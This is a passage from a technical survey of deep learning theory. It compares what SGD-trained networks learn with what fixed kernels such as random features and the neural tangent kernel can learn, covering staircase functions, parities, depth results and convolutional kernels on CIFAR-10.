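Targets that a network can represent in an obvious way can be just as hard. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) begins with a linear target $\langle w^*, x\rangle$, where $w^*$ has length one and $x$ is Gaussian in $d$ dimensions. Random linear features $\langle w_i, x\rangle$ can produce only linear functions whose weight vector is a combination of the $w_i$. With $d/2$ features, the squared error is almost certainly at least one quarter, because a large part of $w^*$ lies outside the random subspace that the $w_i$ span.

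Their main theorem replaces the linear target with one ReLU neuron, $\max(\langle w^*,x\rangle + b^*, 0)$, where $w^*$ has length $d^3$ and the bias $b^*$ is at most about $6d^4$ in size. The features can be any functions of random projections of the input, including the neurons of a deep random network, as long as their size is not exponential in $d$. If a combination of $r$ features with coefficients $u_i$ has a squared error of at most $1/50$, then

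$$r\cdot\max_i|u_i| \;\ge\; \frac{e^{cd}}{200\,d^4}$$

for some constant $c > 0$. Either the number of features or the size of the coefficients has to be exponential in the dimension. A second theorem covers arbitrary features drawn from a fixed distribution, which includes the functions $\kappa(x_j,\cdot)$ of any kernel, but it only shows that some neuron is hard to learn.

The proof resembles the parity argument, with waves in place of parities. A sum of about $6d^2$ ReLU neurons with the same $w^*$ and different biases forms a zigzag wave along the direction of $w^*$. The squared correlation between any fixed function and a wave in a random direction is, on average, exponentially small in $d$. A combination of features with moderate coefficients is therefore nearly uncorrelated with most such waves and can't approximate them. If the features could approximate every neuron in the sum, they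 could also approximate the wave, so there must be at least one neuron they can't approximate. The distributions of Gaussian inputs and random projections are the same in every direction, so the result extends to every $w^*$ of the given length.

Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the bound on the coefficients was unnecessary. Kamath and colleagues proved this with the dimension argument, which bounds the number of features regardless of their coefficients.

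The theorem's error target is very strict. In 100 dimensions, $\langle w^*,x\rangle$ has a standard deviation of a million, while the allowed root-mean-square error is about 0.14. A rough approximation is much easier to learn. Ghorbani and colleagues' result implies that a suitable kernel, given somewhat more than $d^2$ examples, learns all of a bias-free ReLU neuron except the part above degree two, which is only 2.3% of the neuron's average square. Fixed features therefore capture a neuron's coarse shape easily, but not its kink.

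### Deep and shallow kernels

*Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) proves that depth does not enlarge the function space of either kernel for fully connected ReLU networks, even though some functions need far fewer units in a deep network than in a shallow one. On the unit sphere in $\mathbb{R}^d$, with $d$ fixed, the eigenvalue for harmonics of degree $k$ falls like $k^{-d-2}$ for the conjugate kernel and $k^{-d}$ for the tangent kernel, at every depth. Two kernels whose eigenvalues fall at the same rate have norms that agree up to a constant factor, so they have the same function space.

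The rate depends on how the kernel behaves for nearly identical or nearly opposite inputs. For one ReLU layer and inputs with correlation $1 - t$, the conjugate kernel is approximately

$$\hat\sigma(1-t) \approx 1 - t + 0.3\,t^{3/2}.$$

The power $3/2$ makes the kernel slightly rough at $t = 0$, and that roughness determines how fast the eigenvalues fall. Applying $\hat\sigma$ a second time gives about $1 - t + 0.6\,t^{3/2}$. Each layer increases the coefficient but doesn't change the power. The tangent kernel has a rougher term in $t^{1/2}$, so its eigenvalues fall more slowly, and depth doesn't change that power either. The only exception is a single hidden layer without biases, whose kernels have no terms of odd degree above one.

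The Laplace kernel $e^{-c\|x-z\|}$, a simple formula that has nothing to do with networks, has the same eigenvalue decay as the tangent kernel and so the same function space. Bietti and Bach compared these kernels on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of pictures of clothing, with 50,000 training examples:

| Kernel | Layers of weights | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
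| Conjugate | 2 | 98.60% | 90.75% |
| Conjugate | 5 | 98.65% | 90.88% |
| Tangent | 2 | 98.49% | 90.65% |
| Tangent | 5 | 98.46% | 90.50% |
| Laplace | – | 98.39% | 90.38% |

Depth made a difference of at most 0.15 percentage points. With a finite number of random neurons, adding depth could even hurt. In a synthetic test, a random network with two hidden layers did worse than one with a single hidden layer and fewer weights.

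The theorem describes how the eigenvalues fall at very high degrees. Depth does change the eigenvalues at low degrees, as the degeneration of very deep kernels shows. But at any depth, a kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs still needs about $d^\ell$ examples to learn components of degree $\ell$. Bietti and Bach conclude that kernels can't account for the benefits of depth in fully connected networks, but they leave the question open for convolutional kernels. With step functions instead of ReLUs, the function space does grow with depth, but the hidden weights then have zero gradients, so gradient descent can't train them.

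Ganguli and Constantinescu tried to measure what a kernel loses by ignoring depth. Their target is a zigzag wave with $2^{L-1}$ peaks on a circle, which a network with $L$ layers of two neurons each can represent exactly. For kernels with 2 to 10 layers, they measured eigenvalues that fell like $k^{-1.98}$ to $k^{-1.99}$, close to the predicted $k^{-2}$. They estimate that the tangent kernel needs on the order of $4^L$ examples, while the best possible method needs at most about $L^4$.

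The $4^L$ estimate is probably too high, because the proof applies a worst-case bound for all functions of the same norm to this one wave. On a circle, predicting with this kernel is much like drawing straight lines between neighbouring data points, which should follow the wave after a few times $2^L$ examples. That is still exponential, but ignoring constants, it exceeds $L^4$ only beyond 16 layers. Gradient descent didn't find the compact representation either. In the experiments, every network trained on waves with five or more layers ended up predicting a constant.

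### Targets that suit a fixed kernel

All of these limits concern targets with much of their weight on eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues. A polynomial of constant degree $k$ on $n$ inputs involves on the order of $n^k$ eigenfunctions, which is polynomial in $n$. Daniely's guarantee covers these polynomials.

On smooth functions, a kernel can be more accurate than a trained network. Ganguli and Constantinescu fitted the cosines $\cos(k\pi z)$ for $k$ from 1 to 5. With 50 examples, the network had a lower error at $k = 1$, $2.5\cdot10^{-6}$ against the kernel's $3.4\cdot10^{-5}$. With 5,000 examples, the kernel's error was about $10^{-11}$, while a network with 2,048 hidden neurons had an error of about $10^{-7}$.

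Real data are also far from uniform. If CIFAR-10 images were spread evenly over a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, a rotation-invariant kernel could learn little more than a linear function from the 50,000 training images, because there are 4.7 million harmonics of degree two. Canatar and colleagues cite evidence that structure in real data lets kernel methods do better than this.

One proposal is to compute the kernel's eigenfunctions on the actual data and measure what share of the target the leading ones contain. For the tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer, the eigenvalues were almost the same on two MNIST tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. But the leading eigenfunctions contained a larger share of the target for 0s and 1s, and kernel regression learned that task from fewer examples.

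## Targets that trained networks learn and fixed kernels do not

The counting arguments against kernels don't apply to SGD, because SGD changes a network's hidden weights in response to the labels. This doesn't guarantee that SGD finds useful features, but since 2019 researchers have proved that it does for several families of targets. In each family, part of the target is easy to detect, and that part reveals the few directions or coordinates on which the rest depends.

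### One gradient step toward the relevant directions

*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) studies targets that are polynomials of degree $p$ on Gaussian inputs with $d$ coordinates. The target depends on the input only through its inner products with $r$ unknown directions, where $r$ is much smaller than $d$. A fixed kernel needs on the order of $d^p$ examples to learn such a target, however small $r$ is.

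The mechanism is easiest to follow with a single direction $u$ of length one. Write $z = \langle u, x\rangle$ and take the target

$$f^*(x) = \tfrac12(z^2 - 1) + \tfrac{1}{4\sqrt3}\,(z^4 - 6z^2 + 3).$$

The quadratic and quartic terms are orthogonal, and each supplies half of the target's mean square, which is one. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with output weights $a_j = \pm1$. Its neurons come in pairs that cancel, so its output starts at zero. The gradient of the squared loss with respect to the hidden weights $w_j$ is then

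$$-2a_j\,\mathbb{E}\big[f^*(x)\,x\,\mathbf 1\{\langle w_j,x\rangle > 0\}\big],$$

which averages the inputs, weighted by their labels, over the half of the space where the neuron is active. For the quadratic term and a weight vector $w$ of length one, this average has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12(z^2-1)\,x\,\mathbf 1\{\langle w,x\rangle>0\}\big] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\Big(c\,u - \tfrac12c^2\,w\Big), \qquad c = \langle u,w\rangle.$$

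A random $w$ is nearly perpendicular to $u$, so their overlap $c$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$. In 100 dimensions, with $c = 0.1$, the part of the gradient along $u$ has size 0.1 and the part along $w$ only 0.005. The quartic term adds parts of order $c^3$ and smaller. The gradient therefore points almost exactly along $u$, although the neuron started with hardly any weight in that direction.

For a general target, Damian and colleagues show that the leading term is $Hw/\sqrt{2\pi}$, where $H$ is the target's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives) averaged over the inputs. Because the target changes only along the relevant directions, $Hw$ lies in the span of those directions for every weight vector $w$.

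The algorithm takes one large step on the hidden weights, with weight decay (a penalty that shrinks weights) set so that the step erases the initial weights. Each neuron's weight vector becomes a multiple of $Hw_j$. In the example, each neuron then depends on the input only through $z$, and new random biases spread the kinks of the ReLUs over different values of $z$. The algorithm then freezes the hidden layer and trains the last layer, which only has to fit a function of one variable. With $r$ directions, it has to fit a polynomial in $r$ variables, which has on the order of $r^p$ coefficients instead of $d^p$. This second phase is ordinary kernel regression, except that the kernel depends on the labels.

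The first step determines how many examples the method needs. The average of $n$ random vectors of length about $\sqrt d$ has a sampling error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The signal has length about $1/\sqrt d$, so it stands out only when $n$ exceeds about $d^2$. The theorem requires on the order of

$$d^2 r + d\,r^p$$

examples, up to logarithms and a factor that grows when $H$ is close to losing one of the directions. With $d = 100$, $r = 2$ and $p = 4$ this comes to 21,600. The kernel's $d^p$ is $10^8$, or 4.4 million if we count the harmonics of degree four exactly.

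Damian and colleagues tested the one-direction target with $d = 10$ and noisy labels. As the number of examples grew, their algorithm's error fell from 1, the error of always predicting zero, to almost 0, even with only 100 neurons. The errors of random features and the linearized network levelled off at ½ because these methods learned only the quadratic term. The test was small, since $d^2$ is only 100 and $d^4$ is 10,000 when $d = 10$.

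The learned directions are also useful for other targets. After pretraining on about $d^2r$ examples, a new last layer can learn any other polynomial of the same directions from about $r^p$ examples, regardless of $d$. By contrast, Yang and Hu proved that pretraining is useless in a kernel limit. In the ten-dimensional experiment, networks pretrained on at least 100 examples began to learn a new cubic target from a handful of examples. Networks pretrained on 1 or 10 examples needed about 1,000.

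All of this depends on the quadratic term. Without it, $H$ is zero, and the largest remaining signal in the example is of order $c^3$, or $d^{-3/2}$. Detecting it takes about $d^4$ examples, as many as a kernel needs. Damian and colleagues also give a lower bound for every method that uses the labels only through noisy averages of the label times some function of the input, as gradient descent on the squared loss does. The bound suggests that such methods need at least about $d^{p/2}$ examples to learn polynomials of degree $p$ in one direction with a vanishing average Hessian. This sample count is heuristic, because the bound allows worst-case errors while sampling errors are random.

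### Staircase functions

A target can also reveal its coordinates one at a time. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, consider inputs with $d$ independent random signs and targets that depend on a few unknown coordinates $z_1, z_2, \dots$ among them. They compare

$$z_1z_2z_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 .$$

A fixed kernel that has to work for every choice of the three coordinates needs on the order of $d^3$ examples to learn either function. SGD on a one-hidden-layer network, scaled as an average over neurons, learns the second function from a number of examples proportional to $d$, but cannot learn the first from that many.

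The difference lies in how a neuron's weights $u_1, u_2, u_3$ on the three coordinates start to grow. When $d$ is large they start near zero. While the network's output is still small, the gradient pushes $u_i$ in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f^*(z)\,z_i\,\sigma'(u_1z_1+u_2z_2+u_3z_3)\big].$$

At $u = 0$ the factor $\sigma'$ is constant, so the push on $u_i$ depends only on the average of $f^*(z)\,z_i$. For the staircase, this average is 1 for $z_1$ and 0 for the other two, so only $u_1$ grows. Then $\sigma'(u_1z_1)$ varies with $z_1$, and the term $z_1z_2$ pushes $u_2$ by $\mathbb{E}[z_1\sigma'(u_1z_1)]$, which is no longer zero. Once $u_2$ has grown, the term $z_1z_2z_3$ pushes $u_3$ in the same way. For $z_1z_2z_3$ alone, all three pushes are zero at the start, so the weights never leave zero. For $z_1 + z_1z_2z_3$, $u_1$ grows, but $u_2$ and $u_3$ can each move only after the other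 has, so both stay at zero.

Abbe and colleagues call a target a merged staircase if we can order its products so that each adds at most one new coordinate. The function $z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ qualifies, but $z_1+z_1z_2+z_3z_4$ does not. They prove that SGD in this setting can learn a target from order $d$ examples only if it is a merged staircase, and that this condition is also sufficient for almost every choice of coefficients. The merged staircase $z_1+z_2+z_1z_3+z_2z_4$ is an exception. Swapping coordinate 1 with 2 and coordinate 3 with 4 leaves this target unchanged, so the weights on $z_1$ and $z_2$ stay equal throughout training, and the network cannot distinguish $z_1z_3$ from $z_2z_3$.

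The condition is necessary only for learning from order $d$ examples, and SGD may learn other targets from more. The guarantee also gives little quantitative information. The bound on the distance between SGD and its large-$d$ limit grows like $e^{KT^7}$ with the training time $T$, for some constant $K$. The main proof for general merged staircases on $P$ coordinates uses an activation of degree $2^{8P}$, about 17 million for three coordinates, although simple staircases allow ordinary smooth activations. SGD did much better than these figures suggest in a simulation with 100 coordinates, 100 neurons and batches of 150 examples. Training both layers, it learned a four-step staircase, followed the predicted curves closely, and picked up the products in order of size.

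### Two hidden layers that learn together

In staircases, the easy terms guide neurons within one hidden layer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, divide the work between two hidden layers. Their targets have the form

$$F(x) + \alpha\,G(F(x)),$$

a base signal $F$ plus a small, more complicated function of it. The network is a residual network with two hidden layers, in which the first layer's result goes both to the output and into the second layer. SGD trains both hidden layers at once while the output weights stay fixed.

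The first layer learns $F$ with an error of order $\alpha$, because it cannot fit the composite part. The second layer receives this approximation as its input, so it only has to learn $G$ as a function of a few numbers instead of all $d$ coordinates. An error of order $\alpha$ in its input causes an error of order $\alpha^2$ in $\alpha G$. The guaranteed squared error is therefore of order $\alpha^4$, and more examples cannot lower it. Few neurons in either layer switch between on and off during training, so each layer on its own still behaves much like a kernel method, and the gain comes from the second layer using features that the first has learned.

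The guarantee holds for any input distribution. To compare with kernels, Allen-Zhu and Li use inputs with random $\pm 1$ coordinates and a target with $k$ outputs, where output $i$ is $z_i + \alpha z_1z_2\cdots z_k$ for $k$ unknown coordinates, so each relevant coordinate appears as a separate term in one output. With $\alpha = d^{-0.1}$, the network reaches a squared error of $\alpha^{3.9}$ after about $d^{1.8}$ examples. For at least 99% of these targets, every kernel method has an error above $\alpha^2/16$ until the number of examples is of order $d^k$. These sample sizes grow at very different rates with $d$, but $\alpha^{3.9}$ is smaller than $\alpha^2/16$ only once $d$ exceeds about two million.

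Allen-Zhu and Li showed the effect in a much smaller experiment. The inputs were 30 random signs, and the target combined a base signal, made of 15 products of two coordinates, with a composite signal that multiplies four of those products. After a search over widths, learning rates and weight decay, with 500 training examples (1,000 when only the hidden layers were trained), the residual network learned some of the composite signal. Fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers learned none of it, and neither did the conjugate and tangent kernels. The residual network also failed when they made the base signal weaker than the composite signal.

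In this setting, training the layers one at a time would probably fail, because the second layer would be trained on top of a frozen first layer with an error of order $\alpha$. Allen-Zhu and Li report that in their later work, joint training with enough examples also corrects the first layer and removes the lower limit on the error.

### Parities on specially chosen inputs

On uniform inputs, a parity label has zero correlation with each coordinate. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) changes the input distribution so that the $k$ coordinates that define the parity correlate with the label. Half of the inputs are uniform. In the other half, these $k$ coordinates are all $+1$ or all $-1$, while the rest stay random. For odd $k$, the label on this second half equals each of the $k$ coordinates. Over all inputs, each of them therefore has correlation ½ with the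 label, and every other coordinate has correlation zero.

The first gradient step turns some neurons into functions of the sum of the relevant coordinates. A parity depends only on this sum, so a suitable last layer can compute the parity. Both layers continue to train after that, but the learning rate is so small that the hidden weights hardly move. The rest of the proof follows that of Daniely's 2017 theorem, except that the first step has already adapted the features to the target.

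The comparison covers every fixed set of $N$ features with values between $-1$ and $1$. If the last layer's weights have norm at most $B$, then for some choice of the $k$ coordinates the hinge loss is at least

$$\frac12 - \frac{\sqrt N\,B}{2^k\sqrt2}.$$

Always predicting zero gives a loss of 1. A linear function of the relevant coordinates fits the non-uniform half of the data, so fixed features can reach a loss of ½. Getting well below ½ requires the number of features or the weight norm to grow exponentially with $k$.

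The positive result uses exact gradients over the whole distribution, so it doesn't say how many training examples are needed. Up to constants, its error bound includes the terms $k^8/\sqrt q$ and $qk/\sqrt n$, where $2q$ is the number of neurons and $n$ is the number of coordinates. For $k = 3$, both terms fall below one only with more than 86 million neurons and $10^{16}$ coordinates, so the theorem shows what is possible for very large inputs but gives no useful guarantee at ordinary sizes.

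Daniely and Malach therefore also tested a more realistic task, deciding whether the digits in a strip of MNIST images have an odd sum. With one digit, a network of 512 hidden neurons and its kernel-like counterparts performed about equally. With three digits, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, while random features and a network forced to stay in the tangent kernel regime did barely better than chance.

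### How the proofs change training

These proofs replace ordinary training with procedures that are easier to analyse:

| Result | Inputs | Training | Examples, network | Requirement for fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damian and colleagues | Gaussian | One large step on the hidden layer, then the last layer only | $d^2r + d\,r^p$ | $d^p$ examples |
| Abbe and colleagues | Uniform signs | Fresh batches, hidden layer first, then the last layer | Order $d$ | $d^k$ examples for a largest product of size $k$ |
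| Allen-Zhu and Li | Any (signs for the kernel bound) | SGD on both hidden layers, fixed output weights | $d^{1.8}$ in the example | Order $d^k$ examples |
| Daniely and Malach | Half uniform, half with equal relevant signs | Exact gradients on both layers | No count | $NB^2$ of order $4^k$ |

The large first step matters because it changes the hidden weights completely, whereas in the lazy regime they move by a vanishing fraction. Practitioners instead take thousands of smaller steps on all layers. Damian and colleagues leave joint training of the two layers as an open problem, because the dependence between the layers is hard to control. Simulations by Abbe and colleagues suggest that training in separate phases simplifies the proof but is not needed for learning, at least for staircase functions.

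The inputs matter more, because Gaussian vectors and independent signs have no structure, so these theorems do not tell us how much easy signal real data contain. SGD can learn small parities even without such a signal. Ganguli and Constantinescu used Adam, an adaptive version of SGD, to train networks of 512 hidden neurons on the uniform parities where the tangent kernel did at best slightly better than predicting zero. The networks' errors were between $3.2\cdot10^{-7}$ and 0.068. The kernel's error was 16 times as large in the hardest case (four out of 50 coordinates, 5,000 examples) and about three million times as large in the easiest (four out of 30 coordinates, 10,000 examples). Ganguli and Constantinescu cite Margalit Glasgow's proof that SGD learns parities, but it covers only parities of two coordinates.

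SGD also fails on larger parities. Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks with one hidden layer on products of six coordinates, where predicting zero gives an error of 1. With 40 coordinates and 5,000 examples, the best test error was 0.69 after a search over learning rates, weight decay and widths up to 100,000. With 100 coordinates and 50,000 examples, it was 0.98. Yet they built networks with small weights and errors as low as 0.011 by training on the six relevant coordinates alone and adding zero weights for the rest. If SGD found such small weights, a number of examples proportional to $d$ would suffice.

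### When the tangent kernel must have a small advantage

In all of these separations except the uniform parities, a fixed kernel can detect some part of the target. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* examines whether gradient descent always needs this to be true in order to learn. It measures a predictor's edge, which is how far its loss falls below that of always predicting zero. With labels $\pm1$ and the loss $\frac12(\hat y - y)^2$, always predicting zero has loss ½.

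If the network's output is zero at initialization, the tangent kernel must have an edge for gradient descent to succeed, and a short calculation shows why. Let $\phi(x)$ be the gradient of the initial output with respect to the weights, let $C$ be a bound on its length, and let $g = \mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)]$. The gradient of the loss is then $-g$. The predictor $\langle g, \phi(x)\rangle/C^2$, which is linear in the tangent features, has a loss of at most

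$$\frac12 - \frac{\|g\|^2}{2C^2}.$$

If the tangent kernel has no edge, the gradient $g$ must be zero and gradient descent never moves. A gradient estimated from $m$ examples has an error of about $C/\sqrt m$, so descent can reliably start only if the norm of $g$ is at least that large. The tangent kernel then has an edge of at least about $1/(2m)$.

With 10,000 examples per step, this minimum guarantees only that the kernel lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.49995. Gradient descent can reach zero loss while every kernel of reasonable size has an edge this close to zero. The paper's example is a parity in which a small share of the inputs is biased. A linear predictor can use the bias to detect the relevant coordinates, and the model then switches to computing the parity of those coordinates. This switch is built into the model, so the example shows what gradient descent can do on some differentiable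 model, and ordinary networks may behave differently.

The conclusion changes if the initial output is not zero. The paper constructs a problem where the tangent kernel at initialization has an edge of zero, but gradient descent still reaches an arbitrarily small loss. For the squared loss, some other random initialization always gives a tangent kernel with a small edge, but choosing it requires knowing the input distribution. The zero initial output that Daniely, Chizat and others use to simplify their proofs therefore also limits what gradient descent can learn.

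### Fourier complexity and architectural complexity

For functions on a circle, Ganguli and Constantinescu try to predict the size of the gap by comparing two measures of the target's complexity. Its Fourier complexity determines its norm under the tangent kernel, and a function concentrated at frequency $k^*$ has a squared norm of order $(k^*)^2$. The target's architectural complexity is the size of the smallest network that computes it, where size is the sum of products of incoming and outgoing weights over the neurons in all layers. A zigzag wave with $2^{L-1}$ peaks has a frequency that doubles with every layer, but its architectural complexity is at most $6L$.

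They then bound the error of the best possible method for all functions that $L$ layers of width $w$ can build at a total cost of at most $R$. From $n$ noisy examples, this error lies between order $Lw^2R^2/n$ and order $L^2w^2R^2/n$, apart from a logarithm. Dividing the kernel's requirement by that of the best method gives a ratio of at least order

$$\frac{(k^*)^2}{D^2L^2w^2R^2}$$

for a tangent kernel of depth $D$. The gap is therefore large when a function oscillates much faster than the size of its network suggests. If a function has only low frequencies and a small network can build it, both methods need moderate numbers of examples, which fits the kernel's good results on smooth cosines.

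The ratio probably overstates the gap for zigzag waves, since it uses the same worst-case bound as the $4^L$ estimate. It also compares the kernel with the best possible method, which gradient descent does not always come close to. Gradient descent failed on waves with five or more layers, and residual connections, smooth activations and other optimizers did not fix this. A small architectural complexity means that a good network exists, but SGD also needs a path to it, such as the one provided by the easy terms of a staircase.

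### The strength and the quality of learned features

A network's features can change without improving its predictions. In *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*, Göring, London and colleagues distinguish the strength of feature learning (how much the representation changes) from the quality of the features (how much they improve performance). Their experiments indicate that existing theories mostly measure strength. Although networks can outperform kernels by orders of magnitude on staircase functions, they conclude that these theories are not yet a sufficient basis for explaining how well networks generalize.

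In the one-step method, the large step replaces all the hidden weights, so feature learning is strong regardless of the number of examples. With ten examples in ten dimensions, however, the sampling error in the gradient is about three times the signal, so the new weights point mostly in random directions. This explains why networks pretrained on 1 or 10 examples had no advantage on the new target. These networks would score about as high as the ones that found the right direction on a measure that only records how far the weights or the kernel moved.

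*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) takes feature quality into account by analysing the features after training. It bounds the difference between a network's expected loss and its training loss by a multiple of $\sqrt{D_{\text{eff}}/n}$, where $D_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of independent directions among the trained network's tangent features, adjusted for the curvature of the loss. If the model is linear in its weights, $D_{\text{eff}}$ is the usual effective dimension from kernel regression. Training that concentrates the features in a few directions tightens the bound, but the loss is low only if the features also fit the labels. The bound covers new noisy labels at the same inputs, not predictions at new inputs.

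Learned features may also keep some of the preferences of a fixed kernel. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* that training noise steers the changing tangent kernel toward functions that many different weight settings can produce. In ReLU networks, these are the smooth functions, so a network would learn them fastest even while its kernel changes. The argument assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, which is not true of mini-batch noise.

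## Convolutional kernels and convolutional networks on image classification

Theorists chose parities and staircases because they separate networks from kernels. Classifying photographs is a more practical test. Daniely's remark that the conjugate kernel space contains functions nearly as good as trained networks rests on a single CIFAR-10 experiment from 2017. The result of such a comparison depends on how good the best function in the kernel space is, how close a learning algorithm can get to it with 50,000 images, and how good the competing network is.

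### The 2017 experiment

Daniely and colleagues compared ten architectures. Nine had two convolutional layers with filters between 4 by 4 and 6 by 6 pixels, followed by a fully connected layer. The tenth had a single fully connected layer. For each architecture, they trained an ordinary network, with 64 channels in the convolutional layers and 384 neurons in the fully connected one, and a linear classifier on a million random features that approximate the conjugate kernel.

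A random branching procedure generates each feature, starting from the skeleton's output node. It draws a number $k$ with probability equal to the $k$-th coefficient of the dual activation's power series, then picks $k$ incoming nodes at random. It repeats this at each chosen node until it reaches the input, and multiplies the input values there. The visited nodes form one of Liang and Tran-Bach's family trees, with pixels as the last generation. Under the ReLU a node has one child on average, so a typical feature is a product of only a few pixel values. In a convolutional skeleton those pixels tend to be neighbours.

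Both sides trained on augmented data, meaning randomly altered copies of the training images, here with crops, mirror images and changes in brightness and contrast. These are the test accuracies for six of the ten architectures:

| Filter sizes, first and second layer | Conjugate kernel | Network | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 72.88% | 77.09% | 4.21 |
| 6 and 4 | 72.42% | 77.06% | 4.64 |
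| 6 and 6 | 72.25% | 75.52% | 3.27 |
| 5 and 4 | 71.45% | 76.78% | 5.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 69.64% | 73.57% | 3.93 |
| No convolution | 60.01% | 55.09% | −4.92 |

Every convolutional network beat its kernel, by 3.3 to 5.3 points, while the fully connected kernel beat its network by almost five. Kernel accuracy also predicted the ranking of the networks well, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between kernel and network accuracy across all ten architectures.

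This supports Daniely's remark, but only for small networks. A standard 32-layer residual network gets 92.5% on the same test images, so a kernel within five points of a 77% network was still far from good image classification. The experiment also provides little evidence about the theorem. With 50,000 examples, a 1-Lipschitz loss and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the classical bound covers functions of norm up to about 22. For a network to compete with functions of that norm, Daniely's theorem requires on the order of $10^{12}$ channels, before including the architecture factor, but these networks had 64. Daniely and colleagues reported accuracies but no norms, so we don't know whether the good functions they found have norms in that range.

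### Computing a convolutional kernel exactly

In 2019 Arora and colleagues published an efficient exact algorithm for computing the convolutional tangent kernel (CNTK). The same calculation also gives the conjugate kernel, called the CNN-GP for convolutional networks.

For two images $x$ and $z$, the algorithm keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions, $p$ in $x$ and $p'$ in $z$. The entry $\kappa_\ell[p,p']$ measures how similar the channels of layer $\ell$ are at those two positions. With 3 by 3 filters, a layer updates the table by

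$$S_\ell[p,p'] = \frac19\sum_{\delta}\kappa_{\ell-1}[p+\delta,\,p'+\delta], \qquad \kappa_\ell[p,p'] = \hat\sigma\big(S_\ell[p,p']\big),$$

where $\delta$ runs over the nine offsets in a patch. The average compares the two patches pixel by pixel, and the dual activation $\hat\sigma$ accounts for the nonlinearity. (If the signals don't have length one, the formula also needs their lengths.) A second table holds the tangent kernel:

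$$T_\ell[p,p'] = \kappa_\ell[p,p'] + \hat\sigma'\big(S_\ell[p,p']\big)\cdot\frac19\sum_\delta T_{\ell-1}[p+\delta,\,p'+\delta].$$

This is Jacot and colleagues' recursion with an average over the patch added. The kernel value comes from the last layer's table. It is the sum of the entries with $p = p'$ for a network that ends in a fully connected layer, and the average over all pairs of positions for a network with global average pooling.

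Suppose two one-dimensional images with four positions each contain a single bright spot of value 1, in the first position of one image and the third position of the other. Before any layers, the table of products between their positions has one nonzero entry, a 1 at positions one and three. The sum over equal positions is 0, so without pooling the images have zero similarity. The average over all pairs is $1/16$, the same as for either image compared with itself, so the pooled kernel does not depend on where the spot is.

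Pooling also makes the kernel slow to compute. Without it, the recursion needs only entries with $p = p'$, because both patches shift by the same $\delta$, so a pair of CIFAR-10 images needs 1,024 entries per layer. With pooling, it needs all $1{,}024^2$, about a million. The training and test images form roughly 1.8 billion pairs, so each layer needs about $2\cdot10^{15}$ entries. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of images and the square of the number of pixels. Shankar, Li and others estimate that computing the kernel for CIFAR-10 takes around 1,000 GPU hours, whereas an ordinary Gaussian kernel on the same images takes less than a minute.

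Without pooling, the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network depends only on comparisons between matching positions in two images. Sharing filters across positions affects only comparisons between different positions, so it gives such a network no benefit in the kernel regime.

### Networks and kernels of the same architecture

With this algorithm Arora and colleagues could compare infinitely wide networks with ordinary ones of 1,024 channels. To keep the comparison close, they trained the networks with the squared loss and a constant learning rate, and without data augmentation, weight decay, dropout or batch normalization (which rescales each channel to a standard mean and variance within every batch). Depth counts layers of weights:

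| Depth | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best kernel reached 77.43% accuracy, about ten points above the fixed-kernel record that Arora and colleagues cite, but the network of the same depth reached 82.92%. At depth three both kernels were well ahead of their networks. That gap partly reflects how those networks trained, since the one without pooling never fit its training set in 3,000 passes through it.

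Without pooling, the kernel's accuracy stays between 64% and 66% at all depths, while the network's rises by more than 15 points from depth 3 to depth 21 and overtakes the kernel's somewhere between 6 and 11 layers. Pooling raises the kernel's accuracy by 6 to 13 points, more than any other architectural change in the table.

Arora and colleagues conclude that finite width has benefits, and that theories of the tangent kernel regime probably can't fully explain the success of neural networks. Their networks lacked nearly all the techniques practitioners use to improve networks, so the gap of five or six points isolates the effect of infinite width but doesn't measure how far kernels trailed well-trained networks in 2019.

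### Pooling as data augmentation

Later in 2019, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, explained why pooling helps kernels so much. They proved that regression with a pooled kernel gives exactly the same predictions as regression with the unpooled kernel on an enlarged training set that contains every shifted copy of every image. (The proof assumes that a shifted image wraps around at the edges.)

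The argument uses the fact that shifting two images by the same amount leaves their unpooled kernel value unchanged. Regression on the enlarged set therefore gives all shifted copies of an image the same coefficient. The prediction then depends only on the kernel's sum over all shifts, and averaging the unpooled kernel over shifts produces the pooled kernel. Augmenting the data directly would turn 50,000 images into 51 million and make the matrix $G$ about a million times larger. Pooling gives the same result with a matrix of the original size.

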